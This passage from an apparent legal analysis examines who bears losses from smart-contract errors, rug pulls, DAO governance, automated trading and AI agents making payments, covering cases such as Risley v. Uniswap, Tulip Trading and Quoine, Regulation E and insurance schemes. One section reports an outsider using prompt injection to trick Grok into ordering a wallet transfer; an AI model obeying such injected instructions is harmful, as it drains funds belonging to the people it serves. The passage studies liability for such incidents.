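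In *Tiara Condominium v. Marsh & McLennan* (2013), Florida's Supreme Court limited the state's economic loss rule to product liability cases. Product liability law, which let Benavides's family recover from Tesla, would therefore probably block a claim by someone whose software had only lost them money. That person could sue for ordinary negligence instead, but would have to show that the developer owed them a duty to protect their finances.

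The rule doesn't bar claims for damage to property other than the product. An American owner could therefore argue, like a European one, that a defective wallet had damaged the coins, but the defendant would give the same reply, that the coins were undamaged. American courts also disagree about whether software on its own is a product.

Judge Benjamin Cardozo gave the classic statement of the fear of unlimited claims in *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a case about careless auditors, when he warned of "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". This worry is less convincing when the claimants are people whose own deposits a program has lost. In the Aave error, for example, the ledger showed which 34 accounts the program had sold from and how much they had lost.

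A court could allow claims from depositors like these and still refuse claims from people who lost money because a token's price later fell. Cardozo's worry remains serious for free code that anyone can copy, because its author can't know how much money strangers will put into it.

The argument that people can divide the risk by contract works for a shipping company, which can negotiate a better warranty for its turbines or pay less and buy insurance. But a consumer who puts savings into a smart contract can only accept its conditions or leave, and probably can't tell whether they are dangerous.

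Defenders of the rule can answer that savers can use a different platform, deposit less or buy cover from a mutual. They can add that if developers had to repay every loss, they would pass on the cost, and cautious users would subsidise reckless ones. This is a good argument for well-known risks, such as a fall in the price of bitcoin. It is much less persuasive for a hidden bug, which the saver can't price and the developer has some chance of finding.

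Making the developer pay also works only if the developer can afford it. Wagner traces strict product liability to the idea that a manufacturer can insure against accidents and add the cost to the price of its goods. A developer who gives a program away has no price to add it to. An exchange or wallet company that charges fees could cover small losses this way, but not the largest thefts, which exceed what insurers will cover.

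That favours a narrower rule for businesses that charge for handling other people's money. Under it, users wouldn't have to argue about whether a coin is property or data. South Korea's pending legislation on crypto firms' system errors would come close to such a rule.

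## Who can be sued when an automated contract has no operator?

Six people lost money on Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange that runs as a set of smart contracts. They couldn't identify the people who had cheated them, so they sued the people who had built and financed the exchange. In *Risley v. Universal Navigation Inc*, Failla (2023), a federal judge in New York, described them as having "an identifiable injury but no identifiable defendant" and dismissed their claims. The ruling includes a comparison with self-driving cars.

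Anyone can create a token and offer it on Uniswap by depositing it in a pool together with an established asset such as ether. Buyers then trade with the pool. Leaving fees aside, the program sets the price by keeping the product of the two balances constant:

x × y = k

Suppose a fraudster deposits 10 ether and 1 million new tokens, so k is 10 million. A buyer pays in 10 ether. The pool now has 20 ether, so it keeps 500,000 tokens and gives the buyer the other 500,000. The fraudster then withdraws everything, including the 20 ether, and the buyer is left with 500,000 tokens and no pool to sell them to. This is called a rug pull, and the program works as intended throughout.

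### Who controls what after launch

The plaintiffs sued Uniswap Labs, the company that developed the exchange, along with its founder, a related foundation and three investment firms. These defendants had very different amounts of control once the contracts were running.

| Possible defendant | Usual control after launch | At Uniswap, according to the 2023 ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Code authors | None over a contract that nobody can change; a lot if they kept an administrator's key | Labs could release new versions but not alter the old ones |
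| Website operators | Can hide a token on their own site | Labs hid some tokens, but people could still trade them by other routes |
| Data suppliers | Decide what prices or other facts the contract receives | Not relevant, because pools set prices from their own balances |
| Holders of voting tokens | Can change settings or spend shared funds, if the contract allows it | Had votes on spending and on how the exchange developed |
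| Investors | None merely as investors; some through shares or votes | Owned shares in Labs and, the plaintiffs alleged, many voting tokens |

A few token holders can have most of the control even when there are many holders. Uniswap had more than 300,000, but the plaintiffs alleged that ten wallets cast the overwhelming majority of votes on creating the foundation.

### Robbing a bank in a self-driving car

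The plaintiffs argued that sparing Uniswap's developers from liability would be like sparing a technology company whose flawed self-driving cars had hurt or killed people. The defendants replied that the lawsuit was more like suing a carmaker because somebody had used its self-driving car to rob a bank. Failla saw merit in the reply and also compared the lawsuit to suing a payment app over a drug deal. Fortune (2023) endorsed her choice of metaphor.

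A rug pull is like a bank robbery, because the fraudster makes all the harmful choices and the software works properly. The comparison doesn't suit a defect in the code, such as Aave's pricing error, which involved no fraudster and was more like a car swerving into a cyclist by itself.

Failla's ruling doesn't protect developers who write faulty code, because it relied on the finding that outsiders had caused the harm and concerned only securities law. The plaintiffs had asked to cancel their trades, arguing that Uniswap was an unregistered exchange and that the defendants counted as sellers of the tokens. They hadn't brought a product liability claim.

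In many thefts, the thief exploits a bug in the code. A closer comparison would be a car that a hacker can steer because the manufacturer left a security flaw in it. Under the EU's new product liability rules, the manufacturer would still be liable for any covered loss.

The comparison also overlooks Uniswap Labs' website. A carmaker usually can't stop a robbery involving a car it has sold, but a robotaxi company can refuse a passenger. Labs was in both positions because it couldn't change the contracts it had written but could remove tokens from the website it ran. For the website, what Labs knew about each fraud matters a good deal.

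### What did Uniswap Labs know?

In *Nessa Risley v. Universal Navigation Inc* (2025), three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of the securities claims. They agreed that it "defies logic" to hold a smart contract's author liable under the Securities Exchange Act for someone else's misuse of the platform. Their order doesn't bind other courts. They sent the state-law claims back to Judge Failla, who dismissed them permanently on 2 March 2026.

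To win their claim of aiding fraud under New York law, the plaintiffs had to show that Labs actually knew about the particular frauds and gave substantial help. According to the National Law Review's *Token Fraud Decision Sets Limits on Crypto Platform Liability* (2026), their complaints to Uniswap didn't prove such knowledge because they came after the frauds. Failla also compared Uniswap to a bank used by a money launderer and to WhatsApp used to arrange a drug sale.

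CryptoSlate (2026) reports that the plaintiffs alleged that more than 98% of the tokens traded through the website were scams and that Uniswap had collected over $100 million in fees from fraud. But Perkins Coie's *New York District Court Dismisses ‘Scam Token’ State Law Claims Against Creators* explains that they hadn't alleged that the defendants collected any fees during the period the lawsuit covered. Their unjust enrichment claim failed partly for that reason. A company that collected a fee on each trade would have a weaker defence to such a claim.

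The knowledge requirement protects a company from being liable for every fraud among the millions of trades made through its website. But it may also discourage the company from checking tokens, because investigating makes it more likely to learn about a particular fraud. Deliberate ignorance can count as knowledge, but only if the company suspected a specific fact and avoided confirming it.

### Do developers have to rescue lost coins?

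Tulip Trading, a company linked to the computer scientist Craig Wright, sued developers who maintained the software for four bitcoin networks. It said hackers had taken the private keys to its bitcoin, worth about $4 billion in April 2021, and asked for an update that would move the coins to an address it controlled. The High Court in London stopped the claim in 2022, but the Court of Appeal revived it in a judgment by Birss (2023), *Tulip v Van der Laan and ors*.

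The case turned on whether the developers were fiduciaries, people who must put someone else's interests ahead of their own. Birss reasoned that developers hold the passwords to the official copy of the software, so they make decisions on behalf of everyone who owns bitcoin. They might therefore have a duty not to add a feature that enriches them at the owners' expense. Since nobody else can install a fix, they might also have a duty to repair bugs that owners report. Rescuing stolen coins would also take a software update, so Birss thought it arguable that developers had a duty to do this too, once a court had decided who owned the coins.

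The developers answered that they were part of a large, changing group with no organisation. They said miners, whose computers add transactions to the ledger, would refuse to run such an update, or the network might split in two. Other owners might object, because they had relied on private keys being the only way to move coins. Birss replied that trustees often have to favour one beneficiary over another, and that only a trial could establish who controlled the networks.

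That trial never took place. In 2024 the High Court rejected Wright's claim to be Satoshi Nakamoto, bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor. Tulip gave notice on 16 April that it was dropping its case, according to Law360's *Craig Wright’s Tulip Trading discontinues High Court of England and Wales claim* (2024). The Court of Appeal had decided only that the claim was arguable, so no English court has yet held that developers owe these duties.

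The duty not to exploit owners seems clearly right for anyone who really controls the software. A duty to rescue coins is much harder to defend, because two courts in different countries could name different owners and the developers would have to disobey one of them. Birss accepted that this risk might be real but didn't think it should stop the case from going to trial. Mondoh (2025), in *When Code Creates Duty*, warns that a ruling for Tulip could have turned developers into custodians and led some to move to countries that protect them. An order to recover assets is easier to justify against a business that has kept a working administrator's key, as Oasis had when the High Court told it to retrieve the Wormhole assets.

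### Are token holders partners?

Many smart-contract platforms have a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, in which token holders vote on how to run the platform and spend its money. American partnership law may allow a claim against these token holders. In most states, people who carry on a business together for profit as co-owners are partners even if they didn't mean to be, and each is personally liable for the partnership's debts. A DAO that hasn't registered as a company or other legal entity can look a lot like a partnership.

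In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), users of a lending platform sued after a thief tricked a developer into exposing a private key and stole about $55 million. They claimed that the platform had been careless about security. A federal judge in California found it plausible that the holders of the platform's voting tokens were partners, and let the users pursue that argument.

In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), another California judge let a plaintiff who had lost money on the DAO's own tokens argue that three investment firms were liable as partners. Two of the firms, Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, were also defendants in the Uniswap case. The judge dismissed a fourth firm because the plaintiff hadn't alleged enough about its role. Both rulings only allowed claims to continue and did not order anyone to pay.

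This liability could be very harsh. Suppose users lose $10 million and a court decides that all the token holders are partners. Someone with 0.1% of the tokens would owe $10,000 if liability followed holdings:

$10 million × 0.001 = $10,000

But a partner can be liable for the whole $10 million, and would then have to find the other partners and ask them to contribute. Victims would probably sue a well-known investment firm first. It would be fairer to limit liability to holders with real influence, and the Lido ruling is a step towards this because the court looked at what each firm did.

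A DAO can also avoid the problem by registering. Since 2024, Wyoming has let DAOs organise as nonprofit associations whose members aren't personally liable for the association's debts. Victims then have a named defendant, but they can collect only what it owns.

### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade?

The party that profited from an error is sometimes the easiest to find. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whether the trading firm B2C2 could keep the proceeds of trades that no human had reviewed. In April 2017 an oversight at the exchange Quoine left its platform with almost no orders. The platform automatically closed some customers' positions, buying ether for them at whatever price was on offer. The only offers came from B2C2's program, which used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether when it couldn't get enough market data, although the going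 rate was about 0.04.

B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether this way:

at the going rate: 309 × 0.04 ≈ 12 bitcoin

at the fallback price: 309 × 10 = 3,090 bitcoin

Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, pointing out that Quoine's terms made completed trades irreversible, and won damages for breach of contract.

Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 must have known it. A program doesn't know anything, so the majority looked at what its programmer knew or believed, from when he wrote it until the trades took place. B2C2's programmer had chosen the fallback price to protect the firm and hadn't expected anyone to accept it by mistake. One judge, Lord Mance, disagreed. He thought that anyone who saw these trades would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong, and that B2C2 shouldn't keep the money merely because no human was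 watching.

The majority's rule lets traders rely on completed trades, but it also protects programmers who give little thought to errors. If courts applied it to Aave's pricing error, the borrowers would have to show that the programmers of the buyers' software knew or expected that it would profit from such mistakes. Most such software simply buys when Aave offers a discount. *Quoine* also shows that an operator that undoes a bad trade may have to pay damages.

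### Should the website or the data supplier answer first?

Kokorin argues in *The Decentralisation Defence* that websites that provide access to smart contracts should have to give users detailed information and remove unlawful tokens or services from view after someone reports them. The proposal borrows from the EU's rules for online marketplaces and social media. Kokorin would encourage websites to look for illegal activity themselves, but would not require it.

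Removing a token after a report would do little for the first victims of a rug pull, who may not complain until their money is gone. It could protect later buyers, though some would reach the token another way. If the website ignored a report, anyone who lost money afterward could sue more easily, because the report would help to show what the website knew. The Uniswap plaintiffs lacked that kind of evidence. A website would need some way to reject false reports, or people could use them to suppress a competitor's token.

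Kokorin would start with technical standards and guidelines for developers. He thinks a smart contract that carries out a transaction according to its specification is hardly defective, even if the transaction is illegal. That is reasonable for a rug pull, but the specification itself can be dangerous. Tesla designed Autopilot to work on roads other than those its manual recommended, and the jury in *Benavides* still found a defect.

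In *Smart Contract Accountability Problems*, Ter-Martirosyan (2025) proposes making data suppliers liable first. Smart contracts can't look up outside facts, so they depend on services called oracles for this information. In one example, two people bet on a horse race through a smart contract, and the oracle takes the result from a single website that names the wrong winner. The oracle would be liable because it didn't check other sources. If it could show that it had worked correctly, liability would pass to the contract's developers.

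Ter-Martirosyan's rule would let the loser of the bet sue without first working out whose mistake it was, because the supplier would have to show that it was not at fault. In the Aave error, for example, an outsider might find it hard to tell whether the data or the code had failed.

The order makes less sense when the loss has nothing to do with data. In November 2017, a user took control of code shared by more than 500 wallets made by Parity Technologies and deleted it, which left over $150 million of ether unusable. No oracle was at fault, so a claim would have gone directly to Parity. In a rug pull, neither the data nor the code fails, so the buyer could still sue only the fraudster.

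A data supplier may also earn very little from a contract that handles millions of dollars, and may not know who uses its data. Unlimited liability could drive careful suppliers out of business or leave only those with no assets to lose. Capping liability, or limiting it to customers who pay for the data, would make the proposal more workable.

### Free software, free expression and code nobody can change

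The New Law Journal (2023) reported lawyers' concerns that if Tulip won, strangers could bring billion-dollar claims against anyone who had contributed open-source code. That risk would deter volunteers, and EU product liability law already excludes free software supplied outside a business. But Birss's argument relied on control over updates, so it wouldn't obviously apply to someone who had once contributed a few lines and held no password. The duty would fall mainly on the people who maintain the software, and some of them might leave because of it.

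American developers can also invoke the constitutional right to free speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court also accepted that the government may regulate what code does. The free speech argument is strongest for someone who only publishes a program, and much weaker for a company that runs a trading website or keeps a key that can move customers' money.

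The DeFi Education Fund's *Risley v. Uniswap Ruling* welcomes the appeal decision and argues that developers of neutral software shouldn't be liable when other people misuse it. The fund, which Uniswap's token holders voted to create in 2021, has an interest in the question. Its principle is still sound for the bank robbery example, but code that loses money because of its developers' own mistake isn't neutral.

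Developers who can't change a contract after releasing it have a good defense against a claim that they should have fixed it later, but that defense doesn't cover a claim that they released it carelessly. A carmaker can't avoid liability for bad brakes by making them impossible to repair. Making a contract unchangeable is also a design choice, and it has a benefit, since there is no administrator's key for a thief to steal. But if courts hold only those who keep control liable, developers will have a reason to give it up even when users would be safer if someone could fix bugs.

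It therefore seems better to judge developers who run a business by how carefully they tested the code before release, and to require them to fix bugs only if they kept the power to do so. Even then, the saver whose deposit went to a stranger would have to prove that the developers were careless and overcome the legal limits on claims for purely financial loss.

### Why a car comes with a defendant

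Britain's rules for self-driving cars largely remove the need to search for a defendant by requiring one in advance. A car must be insured before anyone may use it on the road, and the 2024 Act will also require a responsible company and, for some cars, a licensed operator. An injured cyclist doesn't have to find out who wrote the software or voted for an update. If bank robbers escape in an insured, listed car and it hits a cyclist while driving itself, the insurer still has to pay for the cyclist's injuries, but it doesn't have to repay the stolen money.

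The insurer pays even though it can't change the car's code. A legislature could therefore choose who pays the victim without first deciding who controls the software, and leave that question to a later recovery claim. Enforcing that choice would be harder. Cars have number plates and use public roads, where the police can stop them, while an anonymous programmer can release a smart contract from anywhere without asking permission. A government could require a website or custodian to name an insurer before it serves customers, but people could still use the contract without going through either.

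## Who bears the loss when an AI agent pays the wrong person?

On 22 February 2026, a stranger on the social network X asked an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde for 4 SOL, about $320 in cryptocurrency, to pay for an uncle's tetanus treatment. The agent sent about 52.4 million tokens of a different cryptocurrency, LOBSTAR, which was its entire holding. Reports valued the tokens at between $250,000 and $450,000. Nobody had hacked the agent, though the stranger's story was probably invented.

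An AI agent that pays people usually has an owner who is easy to find, unlike a smart contract that nobody runs. Being able to find the owner doesn't help much with recourse, because the owner is usually also the person who lost the money.

In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, the agent's creator, Nik Pash (writing as pashpashpash), traced the mistake to a crash. He had given the agent a wallet holding $50,000, and strangers had then created the LOBSTAR token and given the agent 5% of the supply. The crash forced Pash to start a new session, which wiped the agent's record of the strangers' gift. The agent read its old messages and resumed giving small amounts of LOBSTAR to people who begged. It bought about $300 worth, checked its balance only afterwards, mistook all 52 million tokens for the new purchase and sent them all.

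Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, reported a simpler error, in which the agent tried to send 52,439 tokens but sent 1,000 times as many. Pash's version seems more reliable because he could read the agent's records. It also makes him look somewhat worse, since he was running an old version of the software and the bug that caused the crash had apparently just been fixed. A British car owner who skips a safety-critical update can lose insurance cover, and an insurer of AI agents might well want a similar rule.

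### How much was the mistake worth?

The high valuations are the number of tokens multiplied by the price of a recent trade. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* gives $441,000, or about 0.84 cents a token. But the recipient sold the tokens within about 15 minutes for around $40,000, or less than 0.08 cents each, because there weren't enough buyers near the quoted price. The $250,000 figure probably uses the price at a different moment.

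The pricing formula that Uniswap's pools use shows how the gap can arise. Suppose the only buyer is a pool that holds $44,000 and 5.24 million LOBSTAR. Its quoted price is 0.84 cents, so 52.4 million tokens look as if they are worth $440,000. Leaving fees aside, selling them all to the pool raises:

$44,000 × 52.4 / (5.24 + 52.4) ≈ $40,000

No seller could get more than $44,000 from this pool, however many tokens they had. The real market was more complicated but had the same problem.

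This makes the loss hard to measure. Pash had paid nothing for the tokens, and selling them all that day would probably have brought him about $40,000 too. But the price then rose, partly because of the publicity, and SolanaFloor later valued the same tokens at almost $550,000. The agent's wallet also received trading fees and soon held over $300,000.

An insurer that pays in dollars has to choose between these figures, unlike a court that orders the recipient to return the tokens. The insurer should use a realistic sale price and write the method into the policy. If it paid the quoted price, an owner could insure tokens for $441,000, send them to a friend, claim it was an accident, and collect far more than the tokens would sell for.

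Pash could perhaps have tried to recover the tokens as a mistaken payment, though a court would first have to decide whose mistake counts when a program makes the payment. Sikder found no sign that anyone had reversed the transfer.

### When an outsider tricks the agent

In May 2026, an outsider tricked xAI's chatbot Grok into ordering a transfer from a crypto wallet linked to its X account. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* values the 3 billion tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* values them at $174,000 and reports that the outsider returned about 80% of the money, which left about $35,000 in dispute. A group of the token's supporters said the outsider offered to return the money only after being identified.

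It isn't obvious whom the wallet's owner could have sued for the rest, or even who the owner was. Bankr, the service that had automatically created the wallet, said that it held no keys, that nobody at xAI administered the wallet, and that whoever controlled Grok's X account controlled the wallet. But Bankr's system signed and sent the transfer, and Bankr admitted that it had dropped a safeguard against this kind of attack when it rewrote its software. A claimant could make a reasonable case that Bankr was careless, subject to the usual limits on claims for purely financial loss.

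In both Lobstar Wilde's mistake and the Grok transfer, an agent emptied a wallet it had permission to use. American payment law was written for people with bank cards, and it tends to protect customers much better against thieves than against people they have allowed to use their accounts. A theft carried out by tricking an agent partly fits both categories, because a thief causes the loss but an agent the customer authorized makes the payment.

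### Debit cards and the helper who goes too far

Regulation E, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, limits what consumers can lose to unauthorised electronic transfers from their bank accounts. eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* sets the limit at $50 if the customer reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning about it, and generally $500 after that. A customer who ignores a bank statement for more than 60 days can lose more.

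These limits apply only if the transfer counts as unauthorised. CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* excludes transfers by anyone to whom the customer gave the card or other means of access, unless the customer has told the bank that this person may no longer use it. Under the official commentary, the customer is "fully liable" even if that person, such as a family member or co-worker, exceeds the authority given. If a parent lends a teenager a card to buy $40 of groceries and the teenager spends $400, the parent therefore bears the whole $400.

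*Agentic AI Payments* (2026), by the Consumer Bankers Association, which represents American retail banks, applies this rule to AI. The paper followed a two-day meeting the association held with technology companies, regulators and consumer advocates. It concludes that customers may be liable for their agents' mistakes, and that it is uncertain how the law treats an agent that exceeds its authority or has been compromised.

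Lawyers disagree about how settled the law is on who bears the loss. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, it is largely settled that users who give their credentials to an AI agent are responsible for what follows. Klungness, Arruda Rosenthal and colleagues, in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, think Regulation E leaves open what happens when an agent violates its instructions. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warns that agents could dramatically increase what banks have to pay.

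The customer's best argument is probably that the rule concerns a "person", which the regulation defines as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. But an unauthorised transfer also has to come from "a person other than the consumer". If the agent isn't a person, the bank can say that the customer made the payment with a tool. If the company behind the agent is the person, the customer gave that company access. The customer seems likely to lose either way, so Goodwin's position is stronger for simple mistakes.

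Lande's warning is more convincing where the facts are unclear, because the bank has to prove that a transfer was authorised. A bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper told it to do, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). But if the family-member rule applies, the bank only needs to show that the customer gave the agent access.

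Losses from theft are harder to assign. The commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if a thief obtained the card or credentials by fraud, so a customer whose agent leaks a card number to a thief would probably be protected. But an outsider who persuades the agent to pay never obtains the credentials, and the agent uses access that the customer gave it. The customer can argue that this is theft by other means, while the bank can argue that the agent was a helper that exceeded its authority.

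In Britain, the person inside a listed self-driving car usually has a claim against the insurer if it crashes while driving itself. Under Regulation E, however, customers can lose their protection by letting somebody else make payments for them.

### Credit cards leave more room to dispute

The rule for credit cards starts out much the same. CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* limits liability for unauthorised use to $50, but a cardholder is liable when a family member or co-worker who has permission to use the card exceeds that permission.

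A credit card customer can also dispute the purchase itself. Under CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, a charge is an error if it is for goods or services that the customer didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. The customer has to write to the card issuer within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge. The issuer then has at most 90 days to resolve the dispute, and the customer doesn't have to pay the disputed amount in the meantime.

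A second rule lets customers make most of the claims against the issuer that they could make against the seller. They must first try to settle the matter with the seller, and the purchase must generally have cost more than $50 and been made either in their home state or within 100 miles of their address. It is unclear where an online purchase counts as taking place.

Neither rule makes the issuer responsible for a bad decision by the agent. The Consumer Bankers Association describes an agent that buys 500 apples instead of 5. If the seller delivers 500 good apples, it has delivered what the agent ordered. Goodwin expects some customers who regret such purchases to claim that the seller failed to deliver, and thinks the seller, not the issuer, will bear the cost in practice. This may be unfair to a small shop that did nothing wrong.

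### Crypto wallets

Regulation E protects accounts that a financial institution holds for a consumer. If the owner keeps the private keys, no institution holds the account, so the regulation doesn't cover the loss, whether the agent made a mistake or a thief tricked it.

The law is less clear for crypto held at an exchange, because the exchange does hold something for the customer. In January 2025 the CFPB proposed to read Regulation E as covering some of these accounts, but it withdrew the proposal that May. Klungness and colleagues say that the regulation's protections haven't been extended to payments that run entirely on crypto networks.

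The agent, rather than the customer, may choose the payment method. Card networks charge sellers fees that help pay for refunds and disputes, while crypto payments may be cheaper. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that an agent looking for the lowest price could pay in crypto. The customer would save a little on each purchase but might learn only after a mistake that nobody has to refund the money. Banks earn money from card fees, so they have an interest in giving this warning, but the risk seems real.

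### One $1,000 mistake, three ways

Suppose an American consumer tells an AI agent to pay a $1,000 deposit to a local builder. The agent pays another local builder with a similar name, who does no work and won't return the money.

| How the agent paid | Customer's loss if the agent counts as having authority | Customer's loss if the payment counts as unauthorised |
|---|---|---|
| Debit card | $1,000 | At most $50, if reported promptly |
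| Credit card | Nothing if the dispute succeeds, otherwise $1,000 | At most $50 |
| Self-held crypto wallet | $1,000 | $1,000, because no limit applies |

The credit card customer has a good case, because the wrong builder has delivered nothing and the customer never accepted anything from that builder. The case would be weaker if the builder turned up ready to do the work the agent ordered.

The debit card customer may be better protected than the table shows. According to the Consumer Bankers Association, the card networks have voluntarily removed the $50 charge for unauthorised payments and give customers some extra rights to reverse a purchase. The crypto owner can only ask the builder for the money, sue, or try to make the agent's provider pay.

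Businesses have less protection than consumers. State law generally governs their payment orders, and Goodwin explains that a business is usually bound even by a payment nobody authorised if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. A company that gives an agent the right login details could therefore lose the full $1,000, or much more.

### Can the customer sue the agent's provider?

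The payment rules mostly divide losses between customers, banks and sellers. A claim against the company that supplied the agent depends on its contract and on general law, and Goodwin sees this as the main uncertainty.

Some mistakes are easy to judge, such as paying the wrong builder. Others are harder because people can't spell out every condition. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a flight that meets all of the user's stated criteria but leaves only an hour at the connection to clear customs and check the bags in again. The user would say that the ticket obviously had to be usable, while the provider would say that the user never mentioned it.

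Better records could settle some of these disputes. Visa requires providers to register, check the user's instruction and keep details of the transaction. A payment system led by Google has users sign a digital record of what the agent may do, though Klungness and colleagues note that no court has tested this kind of evidence. A good record would show that the agent had paid the wrong builder, but it can't fill a gap in the user's instructions.

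A small claim may not be worth bringing. Many providers' terms require arbitration and bar class actions, and people at the association's meeting doubted that many customers would pursue small losses alone. It is also unsettled whether software can be a legal "agent" with a duty of loyalty to the user. This could matter a lot if a provider takes payments from the shops that its agent recommends.

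### What had regulators decided by December 2026?

American regulators appear not to have settled who bears the loss. When the Consumer Bankers Association published its paper in January 2026, federal regulators and most states had issued no specific guidance on payments by AI agents. The association thought new laws were unlikely soon and might be unnecessary, and it preferred that the industry write its own rules. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026) reports that AI agents came up before Congress in September.

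In November, Wells Fargo told customers that they are responsible for what their AI agents do with their money (PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026)). Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reported that other large banks were trying to keep agents out of customers' accounts altogether, and that lawyers expected lawsuits. In early December, regulators were reportedly looking at whether banks' liability policies for agents were unfair (PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026)).

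Federal Regulation E lets a bank's contract reduce a customer's liability for an unauthorised transfer, but not increase it. A notice like Wells Fargo's therefore matters less than it seems to. If an agent's mistake counts as authorised, the customer was already liable, and if it doesn't, the notice can't make the customer liable for more.

In the EU and Britain, who bears the loss also depends on whether the customer consented to the payment. The EU's 2015 payment services directive and Britain's 2017 regulations normally require the bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer bears at most €50 in the EU or £35 in Britain, unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. Neither law mentions AI agents, so a customer and a bank could have much the same argument as in the United States. Since October 2024, British banks have also had to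 reimburse up to £85,000 to many customers whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer. That rule applies only to fraud, so it wouldn't cover an agent that paid the wrong builder by mistake.

### What American Express has promised

In April 2026, American Express announced that it would protect customers from charges caused by an AI agent's error. Luke Gebb, an executive there, said that errors made by the agent, rather than by the cardholder or the seller, are a new problem that "has not been figured out" (Digital Commerce 360 (2026)). He said the company would stand behind both the cardholder and the seller.

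The small print of American Express' *The next generation of commerce* limits the cover to American Express credit cards issued in the United States. The agent must be registered with the company, use its software tools, and have sent it a record of what the customer approved. The purchase must differ from that record, and the customer must first try to return it, if possible.

If the claim succeeds, American Express pays the full price and other reasonable charges that result directly from the error. But it may refuse a claim if nobody can verify the instruction, such as a request for the "best" product or a "really nice" one. The customer in the builder example would have a strong claim if the right builder's name was in the recorded instruction, and probably no claim if the instruction was "find me a good builder".

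This is a sensible limit because a third party can check the mistakes it covers. But it leaves out vague instructions, and being able to give those is much of what makes an agent useful. The page described the protection as a future offering, with full terms still to come, and American Express kept the right to change it at any time. Customers shouldn't rely on it without reading the terms in force when they buy.

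### AI policies and AI exclusions

If a business supplies or uses AI agents, its ordinary insurance may not cover a payment to the wrong person, because general liability insurance, which most American businesses buy, mainly covers injuries, damage to physical property and certain wrongs such as libel.

Since January 2026, American insurers have had the option to add standard exclusions for generative AI to these policies. Verisk, a company that drafts standard insurance wording, wrote them. The broadest one removes cover for injury, property damage and libel-type claims that arise from generative AI. It could matter a great deal to a business whose chatbot defames somebody or gives dangerous advice, but much less for misdirected payments, because these policies mostly didn't cover them before.

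Exclusions in errors and omissions policies would do more harm, because these policies can cover purely financial losses. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has drafted a broad AI exclusion for such policies and for directors and officers insurance. If a provider's policy contains it, a customer with a good claim over a lost $1,000 would depend on the provider being able to pay from its own funds. Crime insurers often don't pay when a thief tricks an employee, and they could easily treat a tricked AI agent the same way.

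A few insurers sell cover for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 Armilla began offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's, for businesses that face claims because their AI performed worse than expected. Insurers need a measure of normal performance for these policies. They can test how often a customer service chatbot gives a wrong answer, and they could probably test an agent that pays invoices in the same way.

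Lobstar Wilde would be much harder to insure. Pash gave it $50,000 and told it to make no mistakes, to be itself and to have fun. It had been giving tokens to strangers for days with his approval, so an insurer would have had to decide in advance how large a gift would count as an error.

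## Would compulsory insurance on the motor model work for crypto?

Compulsory insurance protects the victims of people who would never have bought a policy voluntarily, and it lets insurers influence who may create the risk. A car owner whom every insurer refuses can't legally drive, but if an insurer refuses to cover the agent Lobstar Wilde because its instructions are too loose, the agent's owner can still run it without insurance.

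Compulsory insurance works for cars partly because of the rules around it. The table lists the seven main parts of the motor model and the closest thing crypto has to each.

| Part of the motor model | Custodians | Smart contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Licence or registration in many countries | None; anyone can release one |
| Identified responsible party | The licensed firm | Only if a business runs the contract or keeps control of it |
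| Compulsory cover | Insurance or reserves in South Korea and Hong Kong | None |
| Direct claim on the insurer | Usually none, because the policy protects the firm | None, unless the user has bought cover |
| Later recovery from the maker | Possible against a supplier, if the contract allows it | Rarely anyone to claim from |
| Fund for uninsured cases | None; some firms have their own reserve fund | None; users sometimes vote to refund a loss |
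| Incident data | Reports to regulators, plus outside firms' counts of thefts | Public transactions, but often no clear cause |

Custodians already have some version of most parts of the motor model. A legislature could add the direct claim against the insurer with a single clause, although insurers would charge more if they had to pay customers even when the exchange had been careless. Smart contracts that nobody runs lack the first two parts, and the rest depend on them.

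### South Korea: from reserves to strict liability

Since 19 July 2024, South Korea has required exchanges and other crypto firms to hold insurance, reserves or deposits against hacks and computer failures. For an exchange that trades in won, these must be worth at least 5% of the customers' crypto that it keeps outside cold storage, with a minimum of 3 billion won (about $2.2 million), according to BKL's *Main Highlights and Implications of the Act on the Protection of Virtual* (2024). The minimum for other crypto firms is 500 million won. Firms must also keep at least 80% of customers' crypto, by value, in cold storage.

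For an exchange that holds $1 billion and keeps exactly 80% of it offline, the required cover is:

$1 billion × 0.20 × 0.05 = $10 million

If thieves emptied its hot wallets, the loss would be $200 million and the cover would pay a twentieth of it.

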